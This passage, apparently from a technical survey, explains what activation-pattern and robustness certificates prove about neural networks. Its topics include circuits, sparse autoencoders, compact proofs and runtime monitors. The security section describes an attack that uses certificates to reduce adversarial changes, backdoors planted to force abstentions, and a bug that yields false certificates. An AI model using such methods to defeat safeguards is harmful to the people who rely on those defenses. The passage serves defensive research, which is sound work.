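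Measurements on one setup can also miss the problem. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared single and batched runs of a small Qwen model. For sequences of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap at about 54% of positions, but a batch of 32 changed none. For sequences of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried changed anything, so a test at only that length would have shown no effect from batching.

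### Training for wider gaps

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to make flips rarer by training the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and added this penalty for each token of the answer:

max(0, m − gap between the top two scores)

The penalty depends on how clearly the top token leads, not on whether it is the correct token. They set the target m to 2Q, where Q is the 99.9th percentile of the changes they had measured in the gap. They justify the factor of two with the reasoning behind the half-gap rule. But Q already includes the movements of both scores, so a gap above Q would survive a change of that size. Still, of the targets they compared, 2Q gave the largest reduction in small gaps relative to the loss in prediction quality.

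With this target, the number of flips fell from 197 to 128, or 35%, compared with the same fine-tuning without the penalty. The share of texts that changed with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. The penalty also made the model less accurate on GSM8K:

| Target m | Flips | Accuracy | Median gap at the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 197 | 35.94% | 0.125 |
| 0.5Q | 177 | 34.65% | 0.125 |
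| Q | 139 | 33.51% | 0.125 |
| 2Q | 128 | 33.06% | 0.125 |

The loss of 1.3 to 2.9 points was statistically significant only for the largest target. Training made small gaps rarer but did not reduce the rounding errors, so the gap at the remaining flips did not grow. A method like MarginGate would therefore still need about the same threshold, although it would recheck somewhat fewer tokens. With a target of Q, a single flip at a gap of 0.875 raised the necessary threshold from 0.75 to 1. The benefit didn't carry over to programming problems, where the trained model's texts changed slightly more often than before training.

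Changing the number format had a much larger effect. For the base version of the same model, batching flipped 320 of 32,640 choices in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in float32. Float32 scores still changed slightly with batch size, so a flip remains possible when the gap is small enough. In 99.9% of cases, the gap changed by no more than 0.000055.

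## What do such certificates establish about an interpretation?

A certificate that holds on the hardware still proves only that some decision stays the same, while people who interpret networks usually claim more. Suppose the inputs of the three-unit network are the temperatures of two rooms, and a researcher explains its output at (1, 2) like this: "Unit 2 detects that the first room is warmer. It is off here, so the output is just the sum of the temperatures." This explanation combines three claims:

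- **Stability:** unit 2 stays off for every input in a stated set.
- **Faithfulness:** on that set, the network really does compute x₁ + x₂.
- **Meaning:** unit 2 detects that the first room is warmer.

Interval bounds prove stability for every input within l-infinity distance 0.5 of (1, 2). Here they also prove faithfulness, because units 1 and 3 stay on throughout that ball and the weights then give the formula exactly. The weights show that unit 2 is on exactly when x₁ exceeds x₂. But they can't show that x₁ comes from a thermometer in the first room, so the claim about meaning needs evidence from outside the network.

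An interpretation can be stable without being faithful. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes an extreme case, an interpretation tool whose biases are so large that it lists the same harmless features for every input. The list is stable but reveals nothing about the model. Conversely, a faithful description of a network near a boundary has to change when a unit switches. A stable answer can also be wrong, as the certified wrong answers to Sudoku puzzles showed.

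### Gradients inside one region

A common way to explain a classifier's answer is to take the gradient of a class score with respect to the input and treat the pixels with the largest derivatives as the most important. Such an explanation is exact within the pattern radius, because the gradient and a constant completely describe each score there.

This exactness is local. The three-unit network computes −x₁ + 3x₂ at (2, 1) and x₁ + x₂ at (1, 2), so raising x₁ lowers the output near the first point and raises it near the second. Both explanations are exact within their certified l-infinity radii, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively, but it is false that raising x₁ lowers the output in general.

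Lee and colleagues also distinguish a stable gradient from a stable label. A gradient can be constant over a region and still be so large that a small step changes the label.

A linear region also doesn't necessarily correspond to a concept. In Lee and colleagues' more strongly regularized digit classifier, some regions contained both 1s and 7s. All the images in a region have the same gradients, so a map of the derivatives of the "7" score looks the same for a 1 as for a 7 in that region. The map is exact for both images, but it can't explain why the network might treat them differently, because that depends on the pixel values that the derivatives multiply. In the less strongly regularized classifier, images in the same region always had the same label.

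### Partial patterns that imply a label

A certificate that fixes every unit covers only a tiny region. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) fix only some units and let the others vary. In the three-unit network, if unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, unit 3 must be on. This holds for every input with x₂ > x₁ and x₁ + x₂ > 0, which is an unbounded region.

To find such patterns for digits, Geng and colleagues ran a network with four layers of 256 units on all the training images of a digit. They kept the units that were on for at least a chosen share of the images, and the units that were off for at least that share. Lowering the share adds units to the pattern, which makes it harder for an image to match. The table shows the results for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images.

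| Share of training images that must agree | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern | Other test images that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

The verifier Marabou then proved that the network gives the label 1 to every possible input that follows the 99% pattern, without restricting the inputs to a ball around an example. The fixed units make verification easier because they need no case splitting.

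They also proved that no input can follow the 99% patterns of two different digits. Some pairs are easy to prove because one pattern requires a unit to be on and the other requires it to be off. But with the 100% patterns, they could construct an input that followed both patterns for any pair of digits.

Geng and colleagues suggest that the 99% pattern is, to some extent, a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. The proof shows only that the network answers 1 whenever these units are in these states. This accurately describes part of the network's behavior, including its answers on 84% of the test images of 1, but it doesn't show that the input is a 1. If an image of random noise followed the pattern, the theorem would guarantee that the network calls it a 1 too. Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Geng and colleagues show a test image that fits the network's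 pattern for 1 but is labeled 7, and they argue that such images look ambiguous to people as well.

The proof also doesn't show that every unit in the pattern matters, because adding irrelevant units to a pattern that implies a label leaves the implication true. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) therefore looks for the smallest pattern that still implies the label. In the three-unit example, both conditions are necessary because unit 3 can still be off if only one of the other two units is fixed. For larger networks, checking candidates with a verifier takes too long, so the method estimates which units are necessary. These smaller patterns may be better explanations, but they come without a proof.

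### Larger regions in language models

A language model's output may depend on much coarser distinctions than its activation pattern does. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the hidden vectors A and B that two prompts produced at the last token after the first layer. They replaced A with A + α(B − A), raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the model's final hidden vector moved.

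For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches as two stable regions and the jump as the boundary between them. For prompts with similar meanings, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The jumps became sharper in larger models and with more training, and randomly initialized models had none.

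In Qwen2-0.5B, a path that appeared to cross one such boundary changed the signs of hundreds or thousands of gates, units that control how much of a signal passes through. If a stable region contains many activation patterns, the pattern is the wrong unit for explaining the model's behavior, because a pattern certificate ends when the first gate switches, long before the behavior changes noticeably.

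Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect. They counted the last-layer gates whose signs differed between the two ends of the path, which doesn't show where on the path the gates switched. Many may have switched at the jump, when the last layer's input changed most. Qwen2's gates are also smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so a change of sign doesn't mark an exact switch between linear formulas. Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Fahradyan and colleagues counted thousands of switches in a small neighborhood in Pythia, which is separate evidence that single-pattern regions are very small.

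Stable regions are harder to certify in one respect, because "hardly changes" has no exact boundary and someone must first choose a tolerance. A verifier could then try to prove that the output varies by no more than this tolerance over a set of hidden vectors, without requiring any particular unit to keep its state.

### Comparing a circuit with the whole network

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is claimed to produce a given behavior. Researchers usually test a circuit by patching, or running the network with all other components fixed at constant values, often zero or their averages. If the output stays close to the original on sample inputs, they accept the circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that the output stays close for every input in a set of balls.

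An ordinary verifier checks one network, so Hadad and colleagues build a doubled network. It contains the original and a copy in which only the circuit runs and every other component is held at its fixed value. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ.

One circuit in the three-unit network keeps units 1 and 3 and sets unit 2 to zero. Its z₃ differs from the original by 2 ReLU(z₂). Within an l-infinity radius of 0.5 around (1, 2), unit 2 stays off, so the difference is exactly zero. Certifying this one decision is enough to prove the circuit faithful there. At a radius of 0.6, z₂ can reach 0.2 and the outputs can differ by 0.4, so the circuit passes only if δ is at least 0.4.

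The verifier needs bounds that account for the input the two halves share. At a radius of 0.4, if the intervals are computed separately, z₃ lies between 2.2 and 3.8 in each half, so the two values could differ by up to 1.6. The true difference is zero, which linear relaxation finds because the formulas for the two halves cancel.

This guarantee depends on the chosen constants, and a component may never take the value zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also define a patching guarantee, in which the circuit runs on a given example while the other components take the values they would have on a second input. The guarantee must hold for every second input in a continuous set. For the example (1, 2), the circuit of units 1 and 3 passes if the second input stays within 0.5 of (1, 2). If the second input is (2, 1), unit 2 supplies a value of 1 and the circuit gives 1 instead of 3.

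The main algorithm finds a circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the guarantee still holds. For each dataset, Hadad and colleagues found 100 circuits by checking samples and 100 by proving the input guarantee, and the table compares the two groups. The components are single units for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. TaxiNet contains camera images from a taxiing aircraft.

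| Dataset | Sampling: components | Sampling: circuits that hold over the whole set | Sampling: seconds | Proof: components | Proof: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 15.8 | 612 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.8 | 180 |

All the circuits found by proof hold over the whole set because the algorithm rejects every removal it can't certify. How often the sampled circuits failed, and how few extra components prevented this, are more informative. The patching results were similar, with between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zero or average values meeting the continuous patching guarantee, depending on the dataset and the value used.

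The guarantee limits how much the circuit's logits, the scores used to pick a label, can differ from the full network's. If every score can be off by δ, the half-gap rule ensures agreement on the label only where the network's leading score is ahead by more than 2δ. The guarantee covers only the final scores, so components inside the circuit can take different values than they do in the full network.

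### More than one minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues also want circuits with no unnecessary components, and show that "minimal" can mean several things. Their example is a network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
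| v₆ | 0 |

The copies cancel, so the network always outputs x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also outputs x₂, and removing any one component breaks it. Hadad and colleagues call such a circuit locally minimal. But v₂ and v₃ can be removed together. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal because no group of its components can be removed. The smallest circuit, {v₁}, is cardinally minimal. Quasi-minimality is weaker than all three and requires only that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal breaks it.

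The removal algorithm finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when a faithful circuit must satisfy both the input and patching guarantees, as long as the patching set includes the input set. Any mixture of component values from different inputs must also match the values that some single input produces.

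Blocking sets give a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one, so a faithful circuit cannot be smaller than the smallest selection that includes a member of each set. Some of the circuits from the removal algorithm were exactly this size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

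The example also shows that a proof of faithfulness and minimality supports the claim that a circuit is sufficient, but not that it is the only mechanism. The circuit {v₁} copies x₂, while {v₂, v₄} computes x₂ by comparing x₁ with whether the inputs differ. Both are perfectly faithful and subset-minimal, but they suggest different algorithms, and the full network contains both. Requiring the smallest circuit favors {v₁} here, but in other cases two circuits can tie for smallest.

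### Stable membership when the data change

A different guarantee covers changes to the examples researchers use to find a circuit. Adding or replacing a few photographs of crocodiles can change which components a discovery method selects for "crocodile". *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) certifies each component's membership in the circuit against such edits.

The certification method deletes each example with 60% probability, runs the discovery method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the component's probability of being selected is above 95%, and certifies it as outside the circuit if that probability is below 5%. In between, the method abstains and also leaves the component out. Because it estimates these probabilities from samples, all these decisions hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

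Suppose someone edits one example. The random deletion has a 60% chance of removing it, and if it does, the remaining data are the same as before. The edit can therefore change a component's selection probability by at most 40 percentage points, so a probability above 95% stays above 55%. Two edits could lower it by 64 points, to 31%, so the certified radius is one edit. In general, with deletion probability p and threshold τ, the radius is the largest whole number r for which pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. Larger sets of examples allow more deletion, and Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59 edits.

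They state the theorem as a guarantee that a component's decision stays the same, but this argument proves only that the majority stays the same. Suppose a discovery method always selects a component when one particular photograph is absent, and adding the photograph lowers the selection probability to 60%. The majority still favors selecting the component, but a new run of the method would abstain.

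Stable membership also differs from faithfulness, as results for the image classifier ResNet-101 show. The table gives the share of images each version labels correctly. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

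A circuit with 94% accuracy on ImageNet-A can't be reproducing the behavior of a network with 7% accuracy. Anani and colleagues argue that the certified circuits capture the concept better because they leave out components that respond to misleading cues, such as the wrist near a digital watch. The images they show support this. But they test each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. The high accuracy may partly reflect a bias toward the circuit's own class, which this test doesn't penalize.

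Anani and colleagues contrast their guarantee with that of Hadad and colleagues, who fix the circuit and vary the input. The two guarantees could be combined by first finding a circuit whose membership stays the same under edits to the data, and then trying to prove that this circuit matches the network on a set of inputs.

### Features that stand in for the model

Researchers often interpret a replacement for part of a language model instead of the model itself, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which stands in for a hidden vector, or a transcoder, which stands in for a feed-forward layer. Ladner and Althoff check whether these replacements stay close to the model when a sentence changes slightly. For each layer, they collect the hidden vectors that paraphrases produce and form their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them. A verifier then bounds how much the original and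 its replacement can differ in any coordinate over this set.

In GPT-2, the certified bound for the layer-1 SAE was below 1, about the distance the paraphrases moved the hidden vector itself. Later layers had larger bounds. Loose verification doesn't fully explain the increase, because the largest differences that attacks found also grew. Training an SAE for layer 6 on worst-case bounds reduced its certified bound by about 90%.

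Even then, Ladner and Althoff could only prove that two or three of the 20 strongest features stayed among the top 20. This may reflect changes in GPT-2's computation rather than a flaw in the SAE. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym, and a faithful list of features should change when the model's computation does. Ladner and Althoff certify each layer separately instead of carrying a set of inputs through the whole model, so their bounds don't cover how errors combine across layers.

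Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, test faithfulness by its effect on predictions. They put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model and measure the loss, a number that is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The original model's expected loss is at most the sum of

- the expected loss with a reconstruction that uses only a fixed pool of features,
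- the average change in loss that the unrestricted SAE causes, and
- a penalty for inputs that need features outside the pool.

They estimate each quantity on held-out text and add a margin for sampling error. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the resulting bounds were lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability. This is a low standard for a language model, and an SAE could meet it while losing much of what the model has learned. The bound also covers only the average loss on text like the test data, so the loss on individual inputs can be much higher. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that their certificate does not concern the meaning or causal role of any feature.

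Faithfulness in one respect doesn't guarantee it in another. Li's margin graph, for example, predicted feature changes more accurately than the standard graph but predicted the model's output less accurately.

### Short proofs as a test of understanding

Another approach uses an interpretation to prove something about the model and judges the interpretation by the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

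In their interpretation, the model attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. Shorter proofs have to cover many inputs at once. In one, Gross and colleagues replace each input with simpler ones that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. They prove that if the model is right on all the simpler versions of an input, it is right on the input itself. Still shorter proofs treat the parts of the model separately and use worst-case bounds for whatever the interpretation doesn't explain.

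The table below lists some of the 102 proof strategies. The number of operations measures the proof's length. The unexplained dimensions are the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behavior after one accepts the proof's assumptions about its structure.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
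| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Parts treated separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Same, without a method for combining bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Further approximations of the attention and direct paths | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

Each strategy comes with a theorem that its calculation never overestimates any model's accuracy. A wrong interpretation can therefore produce a weak bound but not a false one, so the bound's strength is a test of the interpretation's faithfulness. For example, the shortest proofs treat the table of attention scores as if it followed a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be stronger for models whose scores were closer to that pattern.

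The test uses a proof's length and the strength of its bound together, because running every input can give a good bound without any understanding. A proof that is shorter than brute force but still gives a strong bound must use some regularity in the model. In these experiments, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. But a proof can use a regularity that no person would recognize as an explanation, so a short proof is evidence of compression and only indirectly of human understanding. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

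A weak bound is also hard to interpret, so it counts against an interpretation less than a strong bound supports it. In the table, one method for combining bounds doubled the proved accuracy with proofs of about the same length, although the models and the main interpretation stayed the same. The method does use some understanding of the models, since it relies on parts of them that hardly vary. Small errors that look like random noise cause a similar problem. They may nearly cancel in the real model, but a proof has to allow for them adding up in the worst way unless someone can show otherwise.

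The approach has also been useful for more complicated mathematics. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that learned to combine the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The interpretation gave a proof that was three times as fast as running every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The bound was lower for the rest, either because the interpretation fits those networks less well or because the proof's estimates are too loose.

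People wrote all these proofs by hand for a particular kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but uses one set of features for many layers. The proof bounds the reconstruction error layer by layer, much as in the bound for routes through experts. At each layer, it multiplies the error by a Lipschitz constant and adds the error from predicting that layer's features. The bounds were informative for a single feed-forward layer but too loose to be informative for a whole model.

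Much of the loss comes from several features affecting the same unit. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total feature input to a unit. A training penalty raised this average to 80%, while the reconstruction error grew by 20%. The penalized crosscoder is easier to use in a proof because one feature accounts for most of the feature input to a typical unit.

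### When a meaning can be proved

An accuracy bound or a bound on the final scores leaves open whether the model follows the steps that an interpretation describes. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore treat an interpretation as a program with one step for each part of the network. They require the program to match the network in four ways, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

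1. After every step, the program's result so far matches the network's hidden values, translated into the program's symbols.
2. Each step gives the right result when it starts from the network's own translated values.
3. Replacing the network's first few parts with the program's first few steps leaves the output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single part with its step leaves the output unchanged.

Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking each step separately isn't enough. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 20%. Palumbo and colleagues estimate these error rates on test inputs, with confidence intervals, so the result is a statistical guarantee. They applied the conditions to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five variables can be satisfied. According to their interpretation, the first layers read the formula's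 clauses and the later ones test the possible assignments of true and false.

The researchers do not try to formalize whether people can understand such a program, because they consider this subjective and different for each domain. The translation into symbols has a similar limit. A test can confirm that a hidden value matches the symbol "clause 3", but only because the researchers can calculate from the formula what clause 3 is.

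This suggests that a proof can establish the third claim, that an account means what its author says, when the account's terms have exact definitions. "The largest of four numbers" has one, so Gross and colleagues can prove how often a model outputs it. Addition does too, so the same kind of proof is possible for the addition machines that Papazov and colleagues extracted. "Crocodile" and "pathogen" have no exact definition in terms of pixels or tokens. Researchers usually label an SAE feature by summarizing the texts that activate it, so the label is a generalization from examples. Ladner and Althoff show how this can mislead a safety reviewer. In their example, the strongest features for a request about culturing a pathogen have labels about microbes, but after a synonym replaces one word, the labels are about workplace culture. A certificate could rule out such a switch for a given set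 of paraphrases by proving that the same features stay active. Whether "pathogen" is the right name for those features would still depend on the texts used to choose it.

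## What does a fixed activation pattern establish about robustness?

Robustness researchers usually want to prove that a network's label stays the same. A fixed activation pattern doesn't guarantee this, and the label can stay the same even when units switch. To show both cases, we give the three-unit network an output y whose sign is the label, and start from the input (2, 1), where z₃ = 1.

- **y = ReLU(z₃) + 1.** The output is at least 1 for every input, so the label is always positive. But unit 3 can switch when the input moves by 0.25 in the l-infinity norm.
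- **y = ReLU(z₃) − 0.5.** The label turns negative when z₃ falls below 0.5. At (2.15, 0.85), z₃ is 0.4 and all three units are still on. The label can flip as soon as the input moves by more than 0.125, half the pattern radius.

Certifying the label also requires checking that the output keeps its sign throughout the region. While the pattern holds, the second output equals −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5. Its lowest value in a ball of radius ε is 0.5 − 4ε, which is positive for ε below 0.125. The same calculation for the first output gives 2 − 4ε, which is positive for ε below 0.5. But the formula is only valid up to 0.25, so this method can't certify the label beyond that radius, even though the label never changes.

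A fixed activation pattern makes the output easy to check. A verifier doesn't have to consider separate cases for units being on or off, so it can find the output's lowest value over a region with flat sides by solving a single linear program.

The output scores also seem to affect how hard a network is to verify. At ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues verified two networks that classify digits. For an average image, a similar number of units were not provably stable in each, 312 of 48,064 in the large network and 298 of 500 in the small one. Verification took 46 seconds per image for the large network and 312 seconds for the small one. Before the search began, bounds on the scores ruled out an average of 6.9 of the ten labels in the large network and none in the small one. Differences in structure and training may also explain part of the gap in time.

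### Monitors that flag unseen patterns

Activation patterns can also help without a proof about the label. A runtime monitor warns when an input to a deployed network produces a pattern unlike those from training. One purpose is to catch objects missing from the training data, such as a scooter that the network labels as a car.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes such a monitor, built by running the training images through the trained network again. For each class, the monitor stores the activation patterns in one late layer for the images that the network classified correctly. It gives a warning if a new image's pattern differs by more than γ units from every stored pattern for the predicted class. The table shows the paper's results for an MNIST classifier with an error rate of 1.19%. The last column is calculated from the other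 figures.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

A larger γ makes each warning more informative, but the monitor then misses most errors. Even at γ = 2, the network classified about two thirds of the flagged images correctly.

False alarms became a bigger problem outside standard test sets. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, reports that on a laboratory race track, small differences, such as in lighting, could set off the monitor when nothing was wrong. To reduce these false alarms, Cheng uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to bound every monitored unit over all inputs within a distance Δ of each training input. If the bounds prove that a unit is stable, the monitor stores its state.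 Otherwise it stores "don't care" and accepts either state.

An input within Δ of a training input can then never cause a false alarm. Each of its pre-activations lies between the stored bounds, so every unit that the monitor checks has the stored state. Therefore, if an input triggers a warning, no training input lies within Δ of it.

Suppose (2, 1) is the only training input and Δ = 0.2. All three units stay on in this ball, but IBP's bounds are too loose to prove this for unit 3, so the monitor accepts unit 3 in either state. The monitor therefore gives no warning at (3, 0.5), where unit 3 is off, even though this input is at distance 1 from the training input. Loose bounds lead to missed warnings in this monitor, rather than to fewer proofs as they do in a certificate.

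In the laboratory test, the bounds reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs, while the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice on the track about as often as before. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave a warning.

The guarantee does not cover the label, which can change while the activation pattern stays the same. With the output ReLU(z₃) − 0.5, this happens at (2.15, 0.85). Cheng's 2020 monitor would accept that input because it keeps one set of patterns for all classes.

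Researchers still develop monitors of this kind. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) groups training inputs with similar patterns and draws a box around the hidden values of each group. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors object detectors, explains that a detector's own confidence is not enough because detectors make confident mistakes, and an object they miss entirely may have no confidence score.

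### Does a certified label make a model secure?

A certificate for the label guarantees that no attack inside the perturbation set can change it. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue, in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, that users may trust such certificates too much, mainly because a certificate gives a distance within which the label cannot change, whether or not the label is right. Even an input that someone has already tampered with can have a certificate.

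Suppose, for example, that the network with output ReLU(z₃) − 0.5 correctly labels (2, 1) as positive, and an attacker moves the input to (2.3, 0.7). There z₃ is −0.2, so the label is negative. This wrong label is stable up to a radius of 0.7/4 = 0.175, compared with 0.125 for the correct label at the original input. Someone who sees only the altered input and its certificate has no sign that the label is wrong. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed that attackers can produce such inputs for real image classifiers by making large changes.

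*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) explains what a certificate guarantees when the attacker's changes are limited. Suppose no attack moves an input by more than ε, and the system abstains unless it can certify a radius of ε around the input it receives. If it answers, the original input is within ε of the received one, so it lies inside the certified ball and has the same label. This guarantee doesn't cover the attack in the example because that attack moved the input by 0.3, which is more than the certified radius.

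Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee, so the disagreement is mostly about whether real attackers stay within the limit ε. The network's predicted label may also be wrong before any attack. Mangal and colleagues can account for such errors only on average, using test data with known labels. If the true label never changes within ε, a model's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy under every attack within that limit, apart from sampling error in the test set.

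Attackers may also limit their changes by a different measure than the certificate uses. For an image with 150,528 input values, an l2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers l-infinity changes only up to 0.0013, or a third of a grey level. Rotating an image slightly can move it far outside any small ball, even though the image looks much the same to a person.

Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, and that the methods extend to some other changes. For example, a verifier can bound the angle of a rotation instead of the pixels. They doubt that anyone can formally define "looks the same" in general. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

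Certificates can also help an attacker who sees them. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that skips the certified ball around the original input, since no label change exists there. Once the attack finds a wrong label, it uses the certificate at that point to move back toward the original while keeping the wrong label. In the example, the certificate at (2.3, 0.7) allows a step of 0.17 to (2.13, 0.87), which cuts the total change from 0.3 to 0.13. On image classifiers, the attack reduced the median change to the input by more than 10% compared with similar attacks. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping certificates confidential.

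Abstaining creates another weakness. Suppose the system requires a certified radius of 0.12. The original input passes with 0.125, but the radius at (2.01, 0.99) is 0.115, so a change of 0.01 makes the system abstain. To guarantee an answer under every attack of size ε, the original input needs a radius of at least 2ε. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who plant a backdoor during training and later use it to force abstentions. The fallback, which may be a human operator, must then handle the whole workload.

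Bugs can also produce false certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) reports one that anyone who chose a model's initial weights could exploit, even after robust training.

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but warn that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defenses. This criticism concerns how people describe certificates, and describing them precisely largely resolves it. For example, "No l-infinity change below 0.12 can alter this answer" is true and useful, but it does not imply that the model is secure.

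### Why norm balls fit text badly

For images, a small norm ball is a reasonable perturbation set because its members look almost the same as the original. But text is made of discrete tokens. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and almost every point in a ball around that embedding corresponds to no token.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies which token receives the most attention from an attention head, a component that passes information between positions in a text. The certificates cover changes to every embedding in the text of up to 0.001 or 0.002 per coordinate. That is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so they don't cover replacing even one word.

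Activation margins can reveal differences between components. Earlier research had classified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as "duplicate-token heads", which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could certify that the most-attended token would stay the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other.

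The result also depends on the shape of the set. In BERT-tiny, a small language model, two attention heads had equally high certification rates for a ball of radius 0.002. Zhang and colleagues then tested three sets, each built from five paraphrases of a sentence, and certified 43 to 57% of attention choices for one head and 0 to 57% for the other.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how much real text such regions contain. They trained small classifiers to recognize medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A separate model turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checked only the classifier that received them. They compared cubes around each training sentence with boxes around a sentence and several altered versions of it. The table shows the share of regions that the verifier ERAN could certify, followed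 by the share of new altered sentences that fell inside any region.

| Region | Robot questions: certified / sentences inside | Medical queries: certified / sentences inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% / 1.95% | 97.86% / 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% / 38.47% | 5.00% / 28.49% |
| Boxes around altered sentences | 1.80% / 47.67% | 50.09% / 28.74% |

The smallest cubes are easy to certify but contain almost no new sentences. The boxes do better than cubes of similar volume. Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the boxes' certified shares to 11.69% and 61.57%. The comparison favors the boxes somewhat, because the new sentences include the same kinds of alteration that Casadio and colleagues used to draw the boxes.

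A certified region can also contain sentences that should have a different label. When Casadio and colleagues used a language model to rephrase a question about talking to a human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. If the embedding of that sentence falls inside a certified region, the certificate guarantees that the network will mislabel it.

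### Counting edits instead

Other certificates count changes to the text itself instead of using embeddings. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions by deleting random parts of the text and taking a vote among the classifier's predictions. Every perturbed text it covers is a real sequence of tokens, but the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can require many edits.

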